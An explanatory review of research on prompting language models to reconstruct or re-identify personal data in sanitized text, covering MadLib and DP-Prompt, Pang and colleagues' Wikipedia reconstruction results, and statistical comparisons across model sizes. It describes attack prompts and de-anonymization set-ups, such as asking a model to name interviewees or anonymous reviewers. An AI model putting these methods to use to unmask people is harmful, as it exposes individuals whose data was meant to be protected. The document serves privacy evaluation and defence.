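# Recovering personal data from sanitized text by prompting language models, and how success changes with model size

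## What sanitized text is and what an attacker with only a prompt can do

Sanitized text is text in which someone has deleted, masked, replaced or perturbed personal details before sharing it. Hospitals sanitize patient notes so that researchers can study them, and courts sanitize rulings before publishing them. These details are called personally identifiable information (PII), which is any information that identifies a person, either alone (a full name) or in combination (a birth date, a town and a job). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can recover some of the original details, and an attacker only needs to be able to prompt the model. How much the attacker can recover depends on the clues left in the text and on the model's training data.

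An invented example is "My name is Nora Whitfield, I run the only bakery in Ashby, and my number is 555-0142." Six common treatments change it as follows.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Redaction | My name is , I run the only bakery in , and my number is . |
| Masking | My name is █████, I run the only bakery in █████, and my number is █████. |
| Tagging by type | My name is [PERSON], I run the only bakery in [TOWN], and my number is [PHONE]. |
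| Invented substitutes (pseudonymization) | My name is Clara Benning, I run the only bakery in Millbrook, and my number is 555-0178. |
| Word-by-word perturbation | her name was clara whitfield, i walk the last pastry near derby, and my figure is 555-0163 |
| Paraphrase | I own Ashby's one and only bakery; ring me on 555-0142. |

Redaction, masking, tagging and substitution all begin with a search, in which software or a clerk marks details such as names, towns and numbers and leaves the other words unchanged. A mask shows only that something was there, while a tag also shows what kind of detail it was, such as a town, which considerably narrows an attacker's guesses. An invented substitute hides the fact that anything changed. Any detail the search misses stays in the text. In *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, Ochs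 and Habernal (2026) ran a made-up message containing an address on Maple Street through Presidio, Microsoft's open-source removal tool, and the house number survived all four treatments.

Perturbation replaces words with randomly chosen neighbours in meaning, without searching for names. The replacement is sometimes the original word, as with "whitfield" above. *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a man called Tony, originally from Nova Scotia, describes his life in Taichung. Perturbation changes "bills" to "cards" and ruins the grammar, but Tony, Nova Scotia and Taichung all remain. The paper also includes a paraphrase of the same passage, which a language model wrote with some randomness in its choice of words. It reads smoothly and also keeps both places.

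### Direct and indirect identifiers

Removing every name and number from a text can still leave identifying details, such as "the only bakery in [TOWN]". *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1,268 annotated court cases, distinguishes direct from indirect identifiers, as does most later work. A direct identifier is a value unique to one person, such as a full name, mobile number, email address or medical record number. An indirect identifier, or quasi-identifier, is a publicly known fact that does not single anyone out alone but may do so together with others. For example, gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63 and 87 percent of the US population, depending on the estimate.

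*Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), describes the best-known demonstration, from the late 1990s. A Massachusetts state agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees after removing names, addresses and Social Security numbers, and Governor William Weld assured the public that patients' privacy was safe. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter register for a small fee and looked up Weld's birth date and postal code. Only one hospital record matched these and his gender, so she could identify his medical history.

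Some laws only require removing a fixed list of details. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a medical document counts as de-identified if it contains none of 18 listed types of detail. Pilán and colleagues object that no list can be complete, because almost anything can serve as an indirect identifier, such as a person's appearance, the number of their convictions, or the places they have visited. They reserve "anonymization" for the stricter European standard, under which nothing left in the text may lead back to the person, directly or in combination. Language models make the gap between the two standards more serious, because a model can pick weak hints out of ordinary prose and combine them unaided, whereas Sweeney needed two tables with matching columns.

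### What differential privacy promises

Attacks like Sweeney's led computer scientists to look for a guarantee that does not depend on guessing which details are dangerous. The leading one is differential privacy, which dates from 2006. Nissim and colleagues explain it by comparing two runs of the same analysis, one with the answers of a survey participant called John and one without them. A differentially private analysis adds enough random noise that the published result is roughly the same either way, so a reader can learn very little from it that is specific to John.

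Differential privacy does not try to prevent conclusions about a person that could be drawn without their data. If a study finds that red wine goes with a higher risk of some cancer, a friend who knows how much John drinks will draw a conclusion about him whether or not he took part.

A number called the privacy budget, written ε (epsilon), sets how much the two results may differ and still count as "roughly the same". A smaller ε means more noise, which makes the two results harder to tell apart and John safer, but also makes the result less accurate. When the same data is analyzed several times, the total privacy loss is the sum of the separate losses, according to *Differential Privacy for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, an introduction from NIST, the US standards agency.

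Methods that perturb text word by word apply differential privacy to each word instead of each person, so someone who sees the printed word should not be able to tell with confidence what the original word was. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this guarantee holds per word and that the ε values add up across a document. At ε = 3 per word, the seventeen words of Nora Whitfield's sentence have a total ε of 51, which is a far weaker guarantee. These methods also add noise to each word separately, so the words that survive can reveal their neighbours, a weakness the paper calls contextual vulnerability. The label "differentially private" therefore means little without the ε and the unit it applies to. NIST has issued guidelines to help buyers judge vendors' claims, such as a promise that re-identification will be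 impossible.

### The attacker

The attacker in these experiments has the sanitized text and can prompt a language model. Researchers call this black-box prompting because the attacker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, without access to its weights, the numbers set during training. The model is normally instruction-tuned, meaning its developer trained it further to follow requests, as with any chatbot.

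The requests vary in how they present the task. Pang and colleagues tell the model that it is an assistant that restores edited text, show it a worked example and add that "you may have seen the original text". Ochs and Habernal ask the model to act as a privacy auditor, which must first list every hint left in the document and then offer exactly three guesses for each mask. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, directly tell the model to identify the person who gave an interview, and let it search the web.

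The attacker usually sees only the model's reply. Some commercial interfaces also return token probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the reply is "Ashby", the probabilities might show that "Ashford" was almost as likely. Pang and colleagues assume their attacker has this access, although the attack uses only the reply.

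An attacker may also have outside knowledge. Pang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the sanitizing method and the ε. Security researchers routinely make this assumption because a protection should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Other knowledge helps more directly. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 who had written each of 2,000 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference. It named the right person for 55 percent of them. Adding the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt raised the figure to 76 percent with the same model and reviews, so a success rate reflects the set-up at least as much as the model.

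None of this requires a commercial service. An attacker can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are publicly available, and prompt it in the same way on their own machine. Pang and colleagues did this with Meta's LLaMA and Google's Gemma, and Ochs and Habernal used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Access to the weights would also allow stronger attacks, such as retraining the model on pairs of original and sanitized text, but prompting doesn't use that access. A company can refuse a request to its own service or close the account behind it, but Wen and Li point out that nobody can count on such safeguards once other people run the model. Two open-weight models were among the five most accurate set-ups they tested. Open-weight models are also useful to researchers because they stay as they were on the day of release, so they cannot have trained on anything written later.

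### Three kinds of recovery

"Recovering personal data" covers three things. Reconstruction means restoring the removed words, such as "Ashby" in "the only bakery in Ashby". Re-identification means naming the person who wrote the text or whom it is about, for example Nora Whitfield. Attribute inference means guessing a trait from the remaining text, for instance that the speaker is self-employed and lives somewhere small.

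Any one of them can happen without the others. An attacker may restore the town and still not know who the baker is, or find the baker through a local newspaper and never learn the phone number. Pilán and colleagues describe how an attacker could learn something about a person without finding that person's file. If every court case in a collection involving people of one nationality ended in the same verdict, anyone who knew that a given person of that nationality was in the collection would know that person's verdict. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) brought attribute inference by language models to wide notice in *Beyond Memorization*. They argued that research had concentrated on models repeating their training data and had neglected what models can infer from a text they are given.

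The success rates for these three are not directly comparable, partly because the researchers count different things. Pang and colleagues count a passage as a success if the attack recovers at least one removed item. Ochs and Habernal count every masked item separately and accept a match in any of three guesses. Wen and Li count an interview as a success if the right name is anywhere among the candidates the model proposes. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026), a study of a new sanitizing method, reports two figures for the same defence, one for restored words and one for inferred traits.

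A success rate can change greatly depending on whether it is counted per gap or per passage. If a passage has six gaps and a model fills each one correctly 20 percent of the time, independently of the rest, it scores 20 percent per gap but 74 percent per passage when one correct gap is enough. The chance of guessing correctly also depends on the type of data. A coin toss gets a person's gender right about half the time, while a blind guess at a seven-digit phone number succeeds once in ten million.

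### What size could change

A larger model, meaning one with more parameters, might recover more personal data simply because it has memorized more. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of six models from the open Pythia family, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on personal details from their training data. Larger models repeated more of these details word for word, especially email addresses. The models seldom reproduced phone numbers, and size made no difference there. A larger model might therefore have memorized the bakery in Ashby but be no more likely to reproduce the number 555-0142.

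It might also be better at inference, for example at working out the town from a river, a festival and a bus route mentioned in a document that wasn't in its training data. Ochs and Habernal attribute the recent improvement in this kind of inference partly to model size and partly to better reasoning.

A larger model may recover more personal data simply because it follows the request better. An attack prompt calls for an unusual answer in a fixed format, and a model that responds with a summary scores zero even if it could have recovered the data. Pang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 outperformed the 13-billion-parameter version, and they suspect that the larger model handled their prompt poorly.

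Newer models can also do worse because they decline to answer. Wen and Li ran 143 interviews with and without an added instruction not to identify anyone. With the instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, fell from 95 percent correct to zero at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, fell only from 42 percent to 38.5. The older, weaker model would look more dangerous to someone who saw only the run with the instruction. Results also depend on how the model is accessed. Desai and colleagues got no answer from Claude Fable 5.2 on 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but on only 14 when they queried the model directly.

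A fair test of size should therefore compare models that share their training data and training recipe, which in practice means one family released in several sizes. *TRAP* (2026) comes close to this for memorization. It compares five Pythia sizes under a fixed recipe, and size mostly changed how fast the models memorized. Commercial releases rarely allow such a comparison, because a new version may change the data and training as well as the size, and companies seldom publish the size.

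The attack has to stay the same too, with the same sanitized texts, prompt, reasoning effort, number of guesses and scoring rule, and with refusals counted separately from wrong answers. Raising reasoning effort alone took GPT-5 Mini from 25 to 39 percent in Wen and Li's main experiment. Testing whether larger models infer better also requires texts that none of the models has seen in training. If the training data contains the original text or its facts, which is called contamination, a model may score higher because it remembers more rather than because it reasons better.

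## Reconstructing Wikipedia passages scrambled by differential privacy

Pang and colleagues tested whether prompting a language model can undo the noise that differential privacy adds to text. They scrambled 284 64-word passages from Wikipedia and asked fourteen models to restore them. At the lightest noise setting, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered at least one lost detail in 94.01 percent of the passages. They first posted the paper in October 2024 and published it at the security conference RAID in 2025. The newest model they tested dates from June 2024, so the scores are out of date.

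Pang and colleagues chose Wikipedia passages, which are public, because the models had probably been trained on them. This matches the paper's scenario, in which facts become private after a model has been trained on them, for example because someone uses the European right to have personal data erased. A company might then give its model a sanitized document in place of the original, and an attacker who obtained the sanitized document could prompt the model to restore the original.

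### MadLib: noise added word by word

MadLib replaces words one at a time. Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues at Amazon described it in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (2019). MadLib needs a word embedding, a table that gives every word a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. Pang and colleagues used a public embedding called GloVe, with 50 numbers per word. The numbers act as coordinates, so each word is a point in a 50-dimensional space, and "Denmark" should lie closer to "Netherlands" than to "sandwich".

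For each word, MadLib takes three steps:

1. It looks up the word's point.
2. It moves the point in a random direction by a random distance. The distance follows a gamma distribution with an average of n/ε, where n is the number of dimensions.
3. It outputs whichever word lies closest to the new point.

With 50 dimensions, the average move is 12.5 at ε = 4, 6.25 at ε = 8 and about 4.2 at ε = 12, the three settings in the experiment. After a short move, the nearest word is often still the original, so it appears unchanged in the output.

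The privacy guarantee compares any two words that might have been the original, w and w′. For every possible output y,

Pr(y | w) ≤ e^(ε · d(w, w′)) · Pr(y | w′),

where d is the distance between the two words in the embedding. For two words at a distance of 1, an output can be at most 55 times as likely under one as under the other when ε is 4, but up to about 163,000 times as likely when ε is 12. The limit also loosens as the words get further apart. The output may therefore give away the rough area of meaning while hiding the exact word. Feyisetan and colleagues wanted this, because an analyst who studies customer comments needs the text to keep its general sense.

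MadLib's privacy formula includes the distance between words, while the formula for ordinary differential privacy does not, so their ε values are not comparable. Feyisetan and colleagues warn about this and do not claim the classical guarantee. Pang and colleagues nevertheless defend ε = 12 as a common real-world choice by citing the US Census Bureau's settings for the 2020 census, which do not involve distances between words.

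How often words stay unchanged is a better guide. Feyisetan and colleagues ran each word through MadLib 1,000 times, and at ε = 5 every word changed at least 500 times and produced at least 300 different outputs. *Characterizing Stereotypical Bias from Privacy-preserving Pre-Training* (2024), which also combines MadLib with GloVe, treats ε = 5 as high protection and ε = 10 as low. By these standards ε = 12 looks lenient, though the comparison is rough because the meaning of ε changes with the number of dimensions.

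### DP-Prompt: paraphrasing with random word choice

DP-Prompt has a language model paraphrase the whole text. Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023) proposed it in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, mainly to hide an author's writing style. Pang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, as the paraphraser.

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it gives every entry in its vocabulary a score. DP-Prompt clips these scores to a fixed range, divides them by a number T called the temperature, converts the results to probabilities and draws the next token at random. If u_j is the clipped score of token j, its probability is

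p_j = e^(u_j / T) / Σ_k e^(u_k / T).

A higher temperature adds randomness by bringing the probabilities closer together. Suppose the model is about to name a city and "Copenhagen" scores 10 points more than "Stockholm". The odds in favor of "Copenhagen" are about 22,000 to 1 at T = 1 and still 148 to 1 at T = 2. A name in the source text can easily have a lead this large, which would explain why so many names survive the paraphrase.

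The guarantee in the original paper is straightforward. If every score lies between b₁ and b₂, a paraphrase of n tokens has a total privacy budget of

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁) / T.

Pang and colleagues instead give 2mCε/T, where m is the number of tokens and C is the clipping limit. The ε must be a slip, because it is the budget the formula is supposed to calculate. Without it, the formula matches the original theorem only if C is the full width of the permitted range. But the paper's clipping rule limits the length of the score vector to C, so a single score can lie between −C and C. That range is 2C wide, so the original theorem gives 4mC/T, twice as much.

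Either way, the budgets are very large. For a 64-token paraphrase with T = 1.5 and scores spanning a range of 20 (an invented but modest figure), the original formula gives an ε of about 1,700. Pang and colleagues say that a practical budget is hard to reach with this method.

The theorem requires clipping the scores, but ChatGPT does not provide access to them, so Utpala and colleagues ran ChatGPT without clipping. They argue that a guarantee still exists because a computer can only store numbers up to some limit, but they concede that the scores may be large, and the privacy budget grows with them. The theorem also assumes that the paraphrasing model has not trained on the kind of document it is meant to protect, whereas Pang and colleagues list the Wikipedia passages as part of ChatGPT's training data. They report results by temperature instead of ε, which is sensible because the paraphrases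 have no meaningful ε.

### The attack on a Eurovision article

The attack uses a single prompt containing an instruction to restore the text, one demonstration (a scrambled text with its original) and the scrambled target text. An attacker who knows the sanitization method and its ε can make the demonstration by running the sanitizer on any text they already have.

One passage is the opening of the Wikipedia article on the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest. At ε = 8, MadLib turned its first words into "head eurovision song ecuadorian 2014 being the 31st page". The table shows what happened to eight of the passage's details in MadLib's output, in GPT-4 Turbo's reply and, separately, in DP-Prompt's output.

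| Original | After MadLib (ε = 8) | GPT-4 Turbo's reply to the MadLib text | After DP-Prompt (T = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59th | 31st | 59th | 59th |
| Copenhagen, Denmark | lewisham river netherlands | Copenhagen, Denmark | Copenhagen, Denmark |
| Only Teardrops | episode three-inch | Only Teardrops | Only Teardrops |
| Emmelie de Forest | de lands | Emmelie de Forest | Emmelie de Forest |
| European Broadcasting Union | international broadcasting union | European Broadcasting Union | European Broadcasting Union |
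| Danish Broadcasting Corporation | danish producer corporation | Danmarks Radio | Danish Broadcasting Corporation |
| B&W Hallerne | c hip stripe | B&W Hallerne | B&W Hallerne |
| two semi-finals | seven semi-finals | two semi-finals | two semifinals |

Some of these repairs need little knowledge. Anyone who sees "danish producer corporation" next to "broadcaster" could guess the original name. But nothing in "c hip stripe" suggests a former shipyard hall in Copenhagen. The surviving words "eurovision", "song" and "2014" were enough to identify the event, and the model could then fill in the rest from what it had learned about the contest in training.

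The replies also contain details that weren't in the passage. Claude 3 Opus named the three presenters and gave the dates of both semi-finals and the final. LLaMA-3 with 70 billion parameters named the same presenters but added Josh Dubovie, a singer who represented the United Kingdom in 2010. An attacker who doesn't have the original can't tell such an error from a correct recovery.

### Counting what came back

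To score a reply, Pang and colleagues ran Flair, a program that labels names and similar items, on the original text, the sanitized text and the reply. They treated everything it labelled as personal information. Its 18 categories include people, places and dates, but also percentages, laws, works of art and plain numbers, so the "two" in "two semi-finals" may count. Most of what the models recovered about Eurovision would not be personal data in the everyday sense.

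Let O be the set of labelled items in the original, S the set in the sanitized text and R the set in the reply. For one passage,

recall = |(O ∩ R) − S| / |O − S|

precision = |(O ∩ R) − S| / |R − S|

SUCC = 1 if (O ∩ R) − S contains at least one item, and 0 otherwise.

Recall is the share of the lost items that the reply restores. Precision is the share of the reply's new items that are correct. Subtracting S means an attack gets no credit for details the sanitizer left in place. Pang and colleagues average all three measures over the passages.

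A shortened version of the Eurovision example shows how this works:

- O contains 2014, 59th, Copenhagen, Denmark and European Broadcasting Union.
- S contains 2014, 31st, Lewisham and Netherlands.
- R contains 2014, 59th, Copenhagen, Denmark, Malmö and Sweden.

The sanitized text still contains the year, so only the other four items count as lost. The reply restores three of them, so recall is 75 percent. It contains five items that were not in the sanitized text, and three are correct, so precision is 60 percent. The two items counted as wrong are true, since Malmö hosted the contest in 2013, but they are not in the original passage. SUCC is 1. If the reply had restored only "Denmark", recall would have dropped to 25 percent, but SUCC would still be 1.

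At ε = 12, Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored at least one lost item in 267 of the 284 passages, a SUCC of 94.01 percent. Its recall was only 56.41 percent, because on average it restored just over half of what each passage had lost. The gap is wider for weaker models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had a SUCC of 62.68 percent and a recall of 18.21 percent.

SUCC suits someone who considers any leak a failure. Recall is a better measure of how much an attacker learns, and precision of how far the attacker can trust it. All three require an exact match, so "Danmarks Radio" counts as wrong even though it is the Danish name of the same broadcaster. To catch such cases, Pang and colleagues added a fourth measure, SCORE, in which GPT-3.5 rates how well the key information in two texts agrees on a scale from 0 to 10.

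### What happens as the noise grows

The table gives the MadLib results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest LLaMA-2, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. All figures except the average move are percentages.

| ε | Average move | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: SUCC | Recall | Precision | LLaMA-2 70B: SUCC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.2 | 94.01 | 56.41 | 54.70 | 72.18 | 23.05 | 32.28 |
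| 8 | 6.25 | 77.11 | 26.81 | 29.60 | 44.01 | 7.97 | 13.91 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 9.15 | 1.03 | 2.21 | 3.52 | 0.32 | 1.28 |

Lowering ε from 12 to 8 cut Claude's recall by more than half but SUCC by less than a fifth, so judging by SUCC alone would understate the effect of the extra noise. The attack practically failed at ε = 4, where Claude restored something in just 26 passages and, on average, about 98 percent of the new details it offered were wrong. Pang and colleagues also varied ε from 1 to 32 on the LLaMA models, where recall and precision were low at small values of ε and higher from ε = 8 upwards.

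The Eurovision passage suggests why the drop is so steep. If a few surviving words are enough to identify the subject, a model can fill in the rest using what it learned about that subject in training. Once noise has replaced those words too, the model can only guess. That much noise also makes the text less useful to legitimate readers, and Pang and colleagues describe the utility of MadLib's output at small privacy budgets as low.

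### Why low scores on paraphrases do not mean protection

The attack looks far less successful against DP-Prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a SUCC of 30.99 percent at T = 1.0, 30.28 percent at T = 1.5 and 30.63 percent at T = 2.0. GPT-3.5 stayed between 7 and 12 percent.

The main reason is that the paraphrase had left most of the details in place. In the Eurovision passage, every item in the table above survived. The paraphrase dropped mostly trivial details, such as the abbreviations "EBU" and "DR" and the year 2013, which became "the previous year". The formulas exclude anything still in the sanitized text, so the attack had almost nothing left to recover, even though an attacker could read most of the details in the paraphrase without a language model.

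SCORE shows this because it compares whole texts and does not subtract information that survived sanitization. Against DP-Prompt at T = 2.0, GPT-3.5 had a SUCC of only 7.39 percent but a SCORE of 9.71 out of 10. Against MadLib at ε = 12, its SUCC was 80.99 percent and its SCORE was 7.21. A model that returned the paraphrase unchanged would have a SUCC of zero and still get a high SCORE. GPT-3.5 both wrote the paraphrases and did the rating, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution, but Pang and colleagues also write that sentence-level methods like DP-Prompt fail to remove the sensitive information.

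A measure of protection would count the share of personal details the attacker ends up with, whether they survived the paraphrase or the model restored them. In the notation above, that share is |O ∩ (S ∪ R)| / |O|. Suppose a passage has ten personal details, the paraphrase keeps eight, and the model restores neither of the other two. SUCC is 0, but the attacker has 80 percent of the details.

The temperature results also suggest that randomness in word choice was not hiding personal details. If it were, an attacker should do worse as the temperature rises. But from T = 1.0 to T = 2.0, Claude's SUCC hardly changed and its recall rose from 14.23 percent to 16.04 percent.

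The attack can even lose information. The Eurovision paraphrase still mentioned Copenhagen and Emmelie de Forest, but LLaMA-3 70B reconstructed it as an account of the 2013 contest in Malmö.

None of this contradicts the original claims for DP-Prompt. Utpala and colleagues tested it on film and restaurant reviews and measured whether an attacker could tell which of ten authors had written each one. They warned that explicit details such as zip codes or bank information might survive, and proposed that later versions tell the model to replace them with an "X".

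### Did the models remember the passages?

Pang and colleagues argue that the models recovered the passages because they had seen the originals in training and the prompt triggered that memory. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence that the attack works.

Pang and colleagues assumed that the models had trained on the passages they tried to reconstruct. The passages come from WikiMIA, a collection that Weijia Shi and colleagues built for *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), which studies how to tell whether a model has trained on a given text. WikiMIA contains Wikipedia passages about events before 2017, which most models have probably trained on, and passages about events from 2023 on, which older models cannot have trained on. Pang and colleagues used the pre-2017 passages. Their assumption is reasonable because developers routinely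 train on Wikipedia, but the companies behind these models have not published their training data.

The deciding test would be to run the same prompt on similar passages that the models had not been trained on. Pang and colleagues say they could not do this for the models they attacked by prompting, because nobody outside the companies knows what those models were trained on. But a rough version seems to have been possible for LLaMA-2, since its pretraining data ends in 2022 and WikiMIA includes passages about later events.

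They did make this comparison with smaller open models, but they retrained the models on 8,000 pairs of scrambled and original text instead of only prompting them. They then tested them on Wikipedia passages from the models' original training data and on WikiMIA passages the models could not have seen. At ε = 12, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT had a SUCC of 63.80 percent on the familiar passages and 63.57 percent on the new ones, with recall of 19.45 and 17.52 percent. At ε = 8, the difference in SUCC was larger, at 51.80 against 45.35 percent.

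Pang and colleagues take the similar results as confirmation that models trained on a limited amount of text are not capable enough for their attack. A simpler reading is that these models rarely needed memory, since they recovered almost as much from passages they had never seen. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets contain different passages, and one may be harder. It is also weak evidence about Claude or GPT-4, which are much larger and had only one demonstration to learn from. Still, it is the paper's only direct test of the memory explanation, and the results don't support that explanation.

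Other work also shows that an attack can recover text without having memorized the originals. In *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked two other word-by-word sanitization methods. For each scrambled word, their attack combines three estimates: how likely the sanitizer was to turn a candidate into this word, how common the candidate is, and how well it fits the surrounding text. It learned the last two from sentences of the same kind that were not among the originals. On sentences from film reviews, it improved on the best earlier attack by 46.4 percent.

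"Memory" can also mean either that a model memorized the passage itself or that it learned the facts from other sources. GPT-4 Turbo did not repeat the Eurovision passage word for word. Its reply depended on where the 2014 contest took place and who had won the year before, which many news reports and fan pages also mention. If OpenAI had removed that one article from the training data, the reply might well have been the same. This matters for machine unlearning, one of the remedies that Pang and colleagues suggest, which tries to delete particular data from a trained model. Deleting the passage would not help much if the same facts appear on many other pages.

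Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The closest later test is by Meisenbacher and colleagues, who asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to undo MadLib and three other word-by-word methods, with three examples in the prompt. They used restaurant reviews, posts from a mental health forum and emails from the energy company Enron. They measured how close the reply came to the original in meaning and whether a separate program could identify the author, but they did not count personal details.

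The effects were much smaller. At ε = 10, GPT-4o mini raised the similarity in meaning from 0.453 to 0.526 for the reviews (1 is a perfect match), but only from 0.624 to 0.630 for the emails. After the rewriting, a program trained on clean text scored 23.1 percent at identifying who wrote the emails, up from 11.9 percent. The score of a program trained on text that had gone through the same treatment fell from 28.4 to 25.5 percent. These ε values are not comparable with those of Pang and colleagues, because this version of MadLib used 300 dimensions.

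One of the emails contrasts with the Eurovision passage. Its writer mentions Karen, David and Nina and suggests a weekend in Bolinas, a town in California. At ε = 20, all four names survived MadLib, and GPT-4o mini kept them but invented a trip to the mountains. At ε = 1, only "bolinas" survived, and the model recovered none of the three people, writing instead about Collingwood fans and a prosciutto party. It probably could not draw on its training data for Karen's weekend as it could for a song contest. But memorization can't be ruled out, because the Enron emails have been public since 2003 and Meisenbacher and colleagues did not check whether the models had trained on them.

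## Fourteen models compared by size and release date

The attack on scrambled Wikipedia passages mostly worked better with larger models. In all three open-weight families that Pang and colleagues prompted, the largest model recovered more than the smallest. They also report that newer commercial models did better than older ones. But some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the commercial results can't be used to measure the effect of size because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their models' parameter counts.

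The table shows SUCC (the percentage of passages with at least one detail restored) and recall (the percentage of lost details restored) for the 284 passages scrambled by MadLib.

| Model | Parameters | Release or version date | SUCC, ε = 12 | Recall, ε = 12 | SUCC, ε = 8 | Recall, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 7 billion | July 2023 | 62.68 | 18.21 | 38.38 | 6.76 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 13 billion | July 2023 | 53.52 | 16.22 | 18.31 | 3.52 |
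| LLaMA-2 70B | 70 billion | July 2023 | 72.18 | 23.05 | 44.01 | 7.97 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | April 2024 | 68.31 | 20.47 | 51.06 | 10.01 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 70 billion | April 2024 | 82.39 | 31.61 | 59.51 | 12.48 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 9 billion | June 2024 | 70.77 | 20.87 | 45.07 | 8.96 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 27 billion | June 2024 | 75.35 | 24.63 | 54.93 | 11.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | January 2024 | 80.99 | 31.59 | 62.32 | 14.41 |
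| GPT-4 Turbo | undisclosed | April 2024 | 88.38 | 45.09 | 67.96 | 17.54 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | May 2024 | 91.20 | 46.61 | 65.49 | 16.70 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | undisclosed | March 2024 | 64.44 | 23.75 | 50.00 | 10.64 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | undisclosed | February 2024 | 85.92 | 36.31 | 58.10 | 16.07 |
| Claude 3 Opus | undisclosed | February 2024 | 92.96 | 56.73 | 78.87 | 29.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | June 2024 | 94.01 | 56.41 | 77.11 | 26.81 |

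### How much could be chance

Another 284 passages would have produced somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool and gives formulas for the resulting uncertainty. If a model succeeds on a share p of n passages, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For LLaMA-3 8B, p is 0.6831 and n is 284, so the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here means from about 63 to 74 percent. For the difference between two models, A and B, the standard error is

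SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²).

LLaMA-3 70B has a standard error of 2.3 points, and the standard error of the difference is therefore 3.6 points. This gives the 70B model's lead of 14.1 points a confidence interval of 7.1 to 21.1 points. The interval excludes zero, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The next table gives the same calculation for other pairs. Each cell shows the change in SUCC in percentage points, with its 95 percent interval in brackets.

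| Comparison | ε = 12 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B to LLaMA-2 70B | +9.5 (1.8 to 17.2) | +5.6 (−2.4 to 13.7) |
| LLaMA-3 8B to LLaMA-3 70B | +14.1 (7.1 to 21.1) | +8.5 (0.3 to 16.6) |
| Gemma-2 9B to Gemma-2 27B | +4.6 (−2.7 to 11.9) | +9.9 (1.7 to 18.0) |
| LLaMA-2 7B to LLaMA-3 8B | +5.6 (−2.2 to 13.4) | +12.7 (4.6 to 20.8) |
| LLaMA-2 70B to LLaMA-3 70B | +10.2 (3.4 to 17.1) | +15.5 (7.4 to 23.6) |
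| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo | +7.4 (1.5 to 13.3) | +5.6 (−2.2 to 13.5) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +8.1 (3.2 to 13.0) | +19.0 (11.5 to 26.6) |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.1 (−3.0 to 5.1) | −1.8 (−8.6 to 5.1) |

With sixteen comparisons, an interval that barely excludes zero, such as LLaMA-3's at ε = 8, deserves some caution.

These intervals are probably wider than necessary, because all fourteen models worked on the same passages. A famous song contest is easier for any model to recognize than an obscure local election. Miller therefore recommends a paired test, which compares two models passage by passage so that differences in difficulty largely cancel out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which paired analysis was several times more powerful.

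At ε = 12, the 27B Gemma model succeeded on 214 passages and the 9B model on 201. Whether that lead of 13 is statistically significant depends on how many passages only one of the models succeeded on. If their successes were unrelated, there would be about 112 such passages, and the lead could easily be luck. If there were only 43, with the larger model succeeding on 28 and the smaller on 15, the same lead would be statistically significant. Pang and colleagues published only the totals, which don't include this count, so readers can't test this.

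Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 267 passages and the older Claude 3 Opus on 264. Comparing the two models passage by passage would not make this difference statistically significant. Even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had succeeded wherever Opus did and on three more passages, two equally capable models that differed on three passages would show such a one-sided result a quarter of the time.

The formula also accounts for random variation in the model's choice of words, because each score rests on one attempt per passage. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. The formula does not account for a prompt that happens to suit one model better than another.

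### Size within a family

The LLaMA-3 models provide the best evidence that larger models recover more personal data. The 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, and its recall at ε = 12 was about 1.5 times as high (31.61 percent versus 20.47 percent). The 70B LLaMA-2 model also had higher recall than the 7B version at ε = 12, but the difference at ε = 8 could be due to chance.

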